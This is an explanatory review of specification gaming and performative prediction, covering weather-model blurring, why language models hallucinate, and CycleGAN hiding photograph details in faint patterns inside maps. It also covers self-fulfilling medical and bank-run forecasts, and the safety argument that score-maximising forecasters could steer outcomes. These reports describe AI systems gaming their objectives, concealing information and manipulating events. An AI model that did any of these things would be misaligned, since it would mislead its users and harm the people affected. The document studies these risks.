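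Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, traced the effect in GraphCast, an AI model that matched or beat the leading physics-based system at forecasts of up to ten days. Take a quantity that varies with standard deviation 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. If both average zero, the expected squared error is

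$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. A pattern that the model can predict only with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore appear at half its real strength.

GraphCast behaved much as this formula predicts. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature patterns about 400 km across while a coarse version of the model trained. The strength of these patterns in the forecasts soon settled close to their correlation with the truth, and both then rose slowly together. Forecasts for later days, which are harder to get right, were smoother. The full model underestimated the strength of winter storm Eunice when forecasting it three and a half days ahead.

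Their remedy changes the loss. The squared error above equals

$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho),$$

where the first term charges for the wrong strength and the second for putting things in the wrong place. A weaker forecast gets a discount on the second term. Subich and colleagues removed the discount by replacing the $\sigma$ in that term with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1, and the lowest loss is then at $\sigma=1$, full strength. They applied this separately to patterns of each size and trained the existing GraphCast model further for about 26 GPU-days, where building a similar model from scratch takes about a GPU-year. Its effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features it forecasts realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of the strength of tropical cyclones improved as well.

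Another remedy is to have the model forecast probabilities. The European weather centre ECMWF uses the continuous ranked probability score to train a model called AIFS-CRPS, which produces many possible forecasts. For each cell, the score is the average distance between a forecast drawn from the model and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Lower scores are better. In the rain example, a model that puts all the rain in A half the time and all of it in B the other half scores $5-2.5=2.5$ in each cell, or 5 in total. A model that always forecasts five in each cell scores 10, and one that always forecasts all the rain in A also averages 10.

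The new score is still a proxy, though. If it is calculated separately for each cell, a model that puts ten units in each cell half the time and none in either the other half also scores 5.

The blurred forecast of five and five is correct for someone who wants the average rainfall in each cell, but wrong for someone who wants to see a storm that could really happen or to know how heavy the rain could get.

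### Why language models guess

A language model asked for an obscure person's birthday may give a precise but wrong date. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for errors that arise in pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text, and another for why they survive later training.

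Pretraining uses cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Suppose the text includes many sentences that give people's birthdays, but none that give a particular person's. The model then minimizes its loss by spreading its probability evenly over the 365 dates, so a date it generates will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors but have a higher loss, because people writing about birthdays usually state them.

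Kalai and colleagues make this general by turning the language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible but wrong statements and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid ones. They test it on an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen wrong ones, and call its error rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "Is-It-Valid". They prove that the share of wrong statements among the language model's own outputs satisfies

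$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their real share of the text. It also equals the size of the rate at which the loss changes as those probabilities are scaled up or down. If $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so training tends to shrink it. A model that has to judge facts that follow no pattern will therefore make errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

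Whether this is specification gaming depends on which models are compared. If the training text contains no falsehoods, a model that reproduced its distribution perfectly would have the lowest possible loss and make no errors. But when the data are limited, a model that guesses has a lower loss than one that admits ignorance, so a lower loss can come with more false statements.

The loss also measures only how well a model matches its training text, whether or not that text is true. *Innovation* (2026) makes this explicit for an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which counts as a fact anything the source of documents can produce. Real text contains falsehoods, and a model that matches it well will repeat some of them. Other mistakes are failures of ability. The language model DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps,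 counted them correctly.

The second explanation concerns tests. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p,$$

which beats the 0 for "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Now suppose a wrong answer loses $c$ points. The expected score of a guess becomes $p-(1-p)c$, which is positive only if

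$$c<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To make "I don't know" the better answer for any model less than $t$ confident, the penalty should therefore be $t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point at 50% confidence, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination. They propose that each question state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. One model could then be the best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold.

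The arithmetic is certain, but it describes the tests, not how they affect training. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much the pressure to score well on benchmarks changes a model. This half of their account is weaker evidence about purely supervised systems because later training often includes reinforcement learning. It can still apply to them, since a developer who trains several models on text alone and keeps the one with the highest test score will favour a model that guesses.

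### An image network that hid photographs in maps

A network trained to translate images produced something that looks much more like cheating. CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched pairs of examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, used it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. With no matched pairs to supply correct answers, the method uses a reconstruction loss:

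$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert.$$

The first term is small if turning a photograph into a map and back returns the original. The designers hoped this would force the map to show the same streets and buildings as the photograph.

The reconstructions were more accurate than the visible detail in the maps could explain. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found faint, fine variations in areas that had looked empty.

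They added noise to the maps to find where the information was. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was in the faint pattern, not the visible map. They could also add a faint pattern to almost any map and make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice.

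A network that drew only an ordinary map would have had a higher loss, because a street map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, and the network would have had to guess these details. The hidden pattern kept the reconstruction loss low without the close match in meaning that the designers wanted, so this is specification gaming by all three criteria. Chu and colleagues did not retrain the network with a different loss, which would have been the most direct check. But they found that as training went on, smaller changes to a map were enough to control $G$'s output, as one would expect if $G$ was becoming better at reading faint patterns.

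CycleGAN also uses adversarial training, in which two more networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish generated images from real ones while $F$ and $G$ learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. Without the discriminators, $F$ and $G$ could have minimised the reconstruction loss by copying their inputs unchanged, which anyone looking at the "maps" would have noticed. The discriminators ruled that out by requiring the output to look like a map. Since the reconstruction loss still favoured keeping the photograph's details, adding the adversarial loss encouraged keeping them where they did not show.

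Neither loss needed the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Training calculates how a small change to each pixel of the map would alter the reconstruction, and passes this information back through $G$ to $F$. The two networks can therefore develop a code together in small steps that each lower the loss. The training program for an ordinary classifier compares its output directly with a fixed label, so there is no second network to decode such a code. For this reason, Chu and colleagues advise caution with any loss that runs through several networks.

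## Performative prediction: forecasts that change their own data

An ordinary classifier cannot change the labels it is trained on, but people who act on its output may change later labels. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, for example, the bank may charge a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast helps cause the outcome it predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and extend the theory of supervised learning to cover them.

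Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about forecasts that change their own outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecast can still be accurate after people react to it. If forecast and outcome are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the curve of outcome against forecast has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at such a point is called a fixed point. The argument proves that a fixed point exists, but it gives no reason to think that training will find it or that it will be a good one.

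### Stable and optimal models

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and define the performative risk as a model's average loss $\ell$ on the data that its own deployment produces:

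$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Developers rarely know how $\mathcal{D}$ depends on $\theta$. What they usually do is deploy a model, collect new data and retrain:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which means it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A developer can check stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would have responded to models that nobody deployed.

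### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark $x$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model forecasts a chance of heads of $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The true chance is

$$\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x,$$

where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly it responds to the forecast. Take $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$.

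A developer who fits the model to data from before any forecast existed gets $\theta=0.20$. Deploying it makes the coin more biased, and the best fit to the new data is $0.2+0.2\times0.20=0.24$. Further rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence approaches the stable value

$$\theta=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}=0.25.$$

To find the optimal model, let $p$ be the true chance and $f$ the forecast. The expected squared error is

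$$p(1-p)+(p-f)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the error that remains even for a perfectly accurate forecast, and it shrinks as the coin becomes more biased. The other term penalizes inaccuracy. Substituting the coin's formula for $p$ gives a performative risk of $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.333$. The three models compare as follows for coins marked $+1$.

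| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast | True chance | $p(1-p)$ | $(p-f)^2$ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model's forecast is almost seven percentage points too extreme, but it scores better because the exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict.

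Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects by splitting the performative risk into learning, which means fitting the current data, and steering, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.0069, but the coin's response then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

Ordinary retraining fits the model to the current data without optimising the model's influence on that data. If somebody deployed the optimal model and then retrained it this way, $\theta$ would drop to 0.267, then to 0.253, and return to 0.25, while the performative risk would rise from 0.1833 to 0.1875. In this example, retraining removes an exaggeration that had improved the score. A forecaster that accounted for its influence when maximising its score would keep the exaggeration.

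### Where retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards like a bowl (strong convexity), its slope must change only gradually as the data change, and the data must not respond too strongly to the model. The more sharply the loss curves, the more strongly the data can respond without preventing convergence. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor, and in the coin example it shrinks to a fifth of what it was. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

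They also prove that the stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is not too sensitive to changes in the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this can guarantee little, using an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. The example has a single parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, a loss of $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$, and data that respond as $z=0.75\,\theta$. For any fixed $z$, the best choice is $\theta=z$.

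Suppose retraining starts at $\theta=1$, where $z=0.75$ and the loss is $-0.25$. On these data, moving to $\theta=0.75$ lowers the loss to $-0.28$. But deploying the new model moves $z$ to 0.56, which raises the loss to $-0.14$. Each later round also lowers the loss on the current data but raises it after deployment. Retraining converges to $\theta=0$, where the performative risk is at its maximum, even though all three conditions for convergence hold throughout.

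Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear only what confirms their views. The data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it, even if another model would have performed better.

### Clinical models that harm patients and stay accurate

In medicine, the same structure can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients who are likely to live longest. To identify them, it trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, using records from a time when every patient received radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the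 hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients whom the treatment would have helped.

As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Those with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without treatment. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with treatment and 20% without.

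| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors in total | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the policy, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors, goes up. This happens because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have halved the number of treatments without any additional deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

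A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would detect an error, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. The usual response is to retrain. The retrained model predicts 20% for these patients, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. The model is now performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, and its squared error has fallen from 0.24 before deployment to 0.20. Since nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives radiotherapy any more, the new records don't show that the treatment would double these patients' chances of survival.

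Calibration cannot separate good models from bad ones either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any patient's expected outcome. So a useful model has to become miscalibrated, because patients do better than it predicted.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on the hospital's earlier policy and on which patients it now treats:

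| Patients treated after deployment | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

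These results hold for a simple case with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues supported them with numerical experiments, not patient records. In the experiments, harmful models appeared at ordinary treatment effect sizes, and some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. For example, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, exist partly so that patients with a poor outlook are not given treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

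The radiotherapy model meets two of the three criteria for specification gaming, because it scores well and misses the intended outcome. It does not meet the third, because it was not selected for its effect on patients. It was trained to fit old records, and the harm came from the hospital's rule for acting on the forecast. That changes if someone keeps or discards models based on their scores after deployment, because this selects for models that influence the outcomes they predict.

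### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models of mortality, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care, with models of hospital readmission. A high predicted risk of readmission prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes the forecast look wrong.

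Retraining on such data can undo the benefit. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of readmission without follow-up and 10% with it, and the hospital follows up anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. The original model predicts 40%, so these patients get follow-up care and 10% return. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the hospital stops following them up and 40% return. The next model predicts 40% again. No single forecast for the group can be accurate, because any forecast above 25% leads to a 10% readmission rate and any other forecast leads to a 40% rate. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 and is completely wrong every time.

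Randomising the forecast avoids this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that however abruptly people respond, a developer can always use a practical amount of data and computing to find a randomised predictor whose forecasts match the outcomes they cause. The proof covers cases where the forecast affects the outcome but not the information used to make the forecast. In the readmission example, the predictor would randomly give half the patients a risk of 24.9% and the other half 25.1%. The hospital would follow up only the second half, and the average readmission rate across both halves would be 25%, matching the average forecast. The error would show up only in a test fine enough to separate 24.9% from 25.1%.

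Half the patients would still miss out on effective care, and the expected squared error would be 0.19. A model that gave every patient a risk of 25.1% would have an expected squared error of 0.11. It would overstate the risk by a factor of two and a half, but every patient would get follow-up. So steering can also help people if the outcome easiest to predict happens to be the one they want.

The score does not depend on which outcome people want. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A randomised predictor that stays near 50% passes the same tests of accuracy but has a squared error of about 0.25, close to the worst possible. Forecasting 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, and forecasting 100% makes it happen 99% of the time. Both forecasts have a squared error of 0.01, so they would score equally well even if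 the event were a bankruptcy.

### People who adapt to a classifier

People sometimes change their behavior to get a better result from a model. A loan applicant who learns that the bank counts open credit lines may close a few. Researchers call this strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction in which the features change but the outcome does not, so closing credit lines does not make the applicant more likely to repay.

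They simulated it with records of 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. In the simulation, an applicant with features $x$ picks new features $x'$ to lower the predicted risk of default, $\langle\theta,x'\rangle$, at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$. The best choice is

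$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta,$$

so people change a feature more if the model gives it more weight, or if change is cheap (a large $\varepsilon$). When change was expensive, retraining settled within a few rounds. When it was cheap, the bank and its applicants chased each other without end.

This is specification gaming by the applicants, who satisfy the bank's written rule without becoming the safe borrowers it was meant to find. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, rejects the idea that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law renamed. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be fast, drivers fill the road because they want to get home, without trying to manipulate the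 forecast. The radiotherapy patients did not respond to the model at all.

The distinction affects which remedy works. Hiding the model's formula makes the model harder for applicants to game, but it would not have helped the drivers or the patients, because their outcomes depended only on decisions based on the forecast.

### When a trial run confirms the forecast

Developers often test a model on a small group before releasing it widely. If the model's predictions are performative, the group's reaction may mislead the developers. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much worse a model can do on a whole population than on its training sample when either may respond to its forecasts.

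Rodemann and colleagues derive a limit on the error from a worst case in which people in the sample do what the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. Suppose a company tries out a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts. Each time the company retrains the model, the new data agree with it more closely. When the company releases the app to the whole Bay Area, drivers there do the opposite of what it predicts, and the model is far from any that would have worked. Rodemann and colleagues do not suggest that drivers typically behave this way.

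The limit depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change after a deployment. The more a model changes the people it learns from, the less its developers can conclude about everyone else. Repeated retraining on the changed sample weakens the guarantee further. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the model fitted to the original sample and using the later rounds only to estimate how strongly people respond.

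They illustrated the limit with German employment records. Job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and training can make the prediction wrong. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the gap between error in the sample and error in the population was at most 0.30, measured in cross-entropy. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this limit, and the 3% of people whose records had changed accounted for 0.29. The limit is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The records did not include any forecasts that job centres had used, so the example is not evidence that predictions caused the changes.

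### Evidence outside simulations

Almost all of this work is mathematics and simulation. Measuring $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would require deploying a series of models and recording the data each one produced, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has done this. Such a study would cover only the models it tried, and in lending or medicine it could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers usually take a real dataset and add an assumed formula for how people respond, as in the credit simulation.

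Ordinary monitoring can't establish that a model's predictions changed its data, because data also change for unrelated reasons. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, knew of no dataset where anyone had detected a performative change. They propose a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern, then reverses the pattern, and checks whether new cases follow it. The test worked on artificial data streams and on real datasets with an added response to the predictions, with false alarms in up to 20% of runs. Using it on a live system would mean giving some people deliberately arbitrary predictions.

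Online recommendation offers the best opportunity for direct evidence, because arbitrary predictions do little damage there. A platform that predicts a viewer will like a video shows it near the top of the page, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring this influence by the effect of swapping the top two items, and notes that researchers have already studied the effect of position with randomised tests and natural experiments. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on a live platform. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unfamiliar items with the highest predicted quality and randomly divided them into three sets. The platform could recommend items from only one set, so the researchers could compare the items in that set with items in the others that it would otherwise have recommended.

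Experiments like these can show that a prediction changes what people choose, which is the step of the loop from forecast to outcome. To find out whether a real system settles into a harmful stable state, researchers would also have to retrain the model on the choices it influenced, deploy it again, and compare the outcomes with those of people who never received its predictions.

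## Self-fulfilling forecasts and what scoring rules reward

Ordinary retraining does not exploit a forecast's influence on its outcome, but a forecaster would if it accounted for that influence and always gave the forecast with the highest expected score. The theory assumes this kind of forecaster and describes what its score would reward. Whether training ever produces such a forecaster is a separate question.

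### Why honesty pays when forecasts have no effect

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and higher numbers are better. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the same number with the sign reversed. The expected score is

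$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of the expected log score in $p$ is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of $-0.611$, and a forecast of 90% has an expected score of $-0.765$.

The quadratic score is $2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value equals

$$\sum_j q_j^2-\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2.$$

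The forecaster controls only the second sum, which is smallest when the forecast is honest. Rules like these, which give the honest forecast the highest expected score, are called proper scoring rules. They are strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

Both arguments assume that $q$ is fixed, but even an honest forecaster's score depends on $q$. Its expected logarithmic score is $-0.693$ for an event with a 50% chance, $-0.325$ at 90%, and 0 for a certain event. This is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot change $q$, but if it can, the score rewards it for making the outcome more certain.

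### Accurate forecasts rarely score best

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecast's influence on the event with a function $f$. If the forecaster reports $p$, the event has probability $f(p)$. The paper counts a report as honest if it is a fixed point, where $f(p)=p$.

Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true chance is $p$. With two outcomes and a smooth rule, the expected score of a forecast $p$ when the true chance is $q$ is $G(p)+G'(p)(q-p)$. Putting $f(p)$ in place of $q$ and differentiating gives the slope of the score that the forecaster faces:

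$$G''(p)\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr)+G'(p)\,f'(p).$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards moving the event's probability to where the event is easier to predict. At a fixed point, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, so a slightly inaccurate forecast scores better. The exceptions are when a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability, so $f'(p)=0$, and when the forecast is exactly 50%, where $G'(p)=0$ for both of the scores above.

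Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these exceptions have probability zero. If $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The result holds for every sufficiently smooth strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes.

Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error:

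$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

For the quadratic score, the fraction is $p-\tfrac12$. The coin that responds to its forecast had a slope of 0.2 and a best-scoring forecast of 83.3%, so the error should be $0.2\times0.333$, or 6.7 percentage points, which matches the exaggeration found earlier.

The general bound, for any number of outcomes, is

$$\lVert p-f(p)\rVert\le\frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}.$$

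The left side is the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the true probabilities change with the forecast, $L_G$ is the steepest slope of $G$, and $\gamma$ is its smallest curvature. The error is therefore small when the forecast has little influence on the true probabilities. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, the forecast probability is off by at most $L_f/2$, or 10 percentage points for the coin. The logarithmic score has no finite $L_G$, but a version of the bound evaluated at the forecast itself gives about 22 percentage points times $L_f$.

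### Two outcomes can be repaired, three cannot

The error depends on $G'/G''$, and with two outcomes a designer can make that fraction as small as they like. If the rule has $G'(p)=e^{Kp}$, for example, the fraction is $1/K$ everywhere, so the error is at most $L_f/K$. Keeping the coin's forecaster within one percentage point requires $K=20$.

The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting becomes very uneven. A small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score by an amount proportional to $G''(p)=Ke^{Kp}$. With $K=20$, the penalty for the same misreport is about 22,000 times as large when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well in one part of the range and badly in the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the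 permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof uses the contours of $G$, the lines along which an honest forecaster's expected score stays the same. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, so the forecaster can move along a contour, which two outcomes don't allow. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an $f$ under which misreporting along a contour shifts the true probabilities to where $G$ is higher and outcomes are easier to predict. The gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong, whatever the rule.

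This result covers the worst case, and the error it guarantees is small. For weak influence, the constants in the proof give a minimum of roughly $0.013\,L_f$. No scoring rule can fix the problem completely, but one may still be good enough in practice.

To see how large the errors might typically be, they computed the best-scoring forecasts for randomly generated influence functions with five outcomes, using the quadratic score. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.042 and 0.138. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. The average distance from the forecast to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. Errors were weakly correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31). They were also larger when the fixed point was far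 from an even spread over the outcomes, and this relationship was somewhat stronger.

These simulations show which forecast an ideal score-maximiser would choose. They involved no model training, and they used randomly drawn linear influence functions rather than functions measured from a real audience.

### The bank run

An inaccuracy of a few points may matter less than which outcome the forecaster brings about. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a chance $p$, the true chance becomes

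$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a forecast of any of these is exactly right. Their expected logarithmic scores are $-0.325$, $-0.673$ and $-0.325$. An AI that can only give accurate forecasts therefore scores equally well with a probable run or a probable calm, and better with either than with the uncertain state, although the difference between a run and calm matters to depositors. Under any strictly proper rule, the middle forecast would score lower than at least one of the others, because $G$ curves upwards and so is always higher at one of the two ends than in the middle.

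The tie disappears if the AI is allowed to give any forecast. The table also shows the best forecast on the calm side and the best forecast overall.

| Forecast chance of a run | True chance | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (best on the calm side) | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% (best overall) | 93.7% | −0.252 |

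The AI scores best by forecasting that a run is probable and overstating its chance. Readers respond more strongly near 90%, where $f$ has a slope of 0.64, than near 10%, where the slope is 0.40, so exaggerating a high forecast makes the outcome more certain than exaggerating a low one. Under the quadratic score, the AI would do best by forecasting a run at 100%, which would make the true chance 94.6%.

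Repeated retraining would instead settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above. It could also end in a run, but that would depend on the starting point rather than the score.

### The safety argument and the reply

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to powerful language models used to predict the world. Suppose people train a model on past share prices and news, ask it for a price a year from now, and trade on the answer. If the model takes their trading into account, several forecasts may be self-consistent. For example, a forecast of a fall could come true by causing a sell-off.

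Even a myopic model, which picks each output only for its immediate score, could pick a forecast that makes the predicted outcome nearly certain. Hubinger and colleagues worry that highly predictable worlds are generally not good, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

Even if nobody would act on a forecast of disaster, the argument goes, this would only favour predictable futures that look good to the forecast's readers, who may judge a distant and unfamiliar future badly. Forecasts of bad outcomes can also sometimes fulfil themselves. An investor who reads that the market will fall does better to sell, even though everyone would prefer that nobody did.

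The argument depends on a forecaster that chooses among forecasts by their expected score. Purely supervised training on historical data gives no direct reason to expect one, because the model's own forecasts never influenced those data. Hubinger and colleagues concede this, but add that the data contain no cases where the model's forecast should have had an effect and didn't, so training does not penalise reasoning about such effects either. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalises. The training text also contains many examples of people reasoning about how predictions will change events.

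Even a model that takes its influence into account need not exploit it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish forecasting the effects of one's own output from choosing the output for those effects. Oesterheld and colleagues make a related point that an AI trained only on historical data may simply keep adjusting its forecast to match its picture of the world, while that picture changes in response to the forecast. This process can settle only at a fixed point, where the forecast is accurate. Which fixed point the AI reaches would depend on where it started. In the bank example, it could still reach 90%, but the process would not favour a run.

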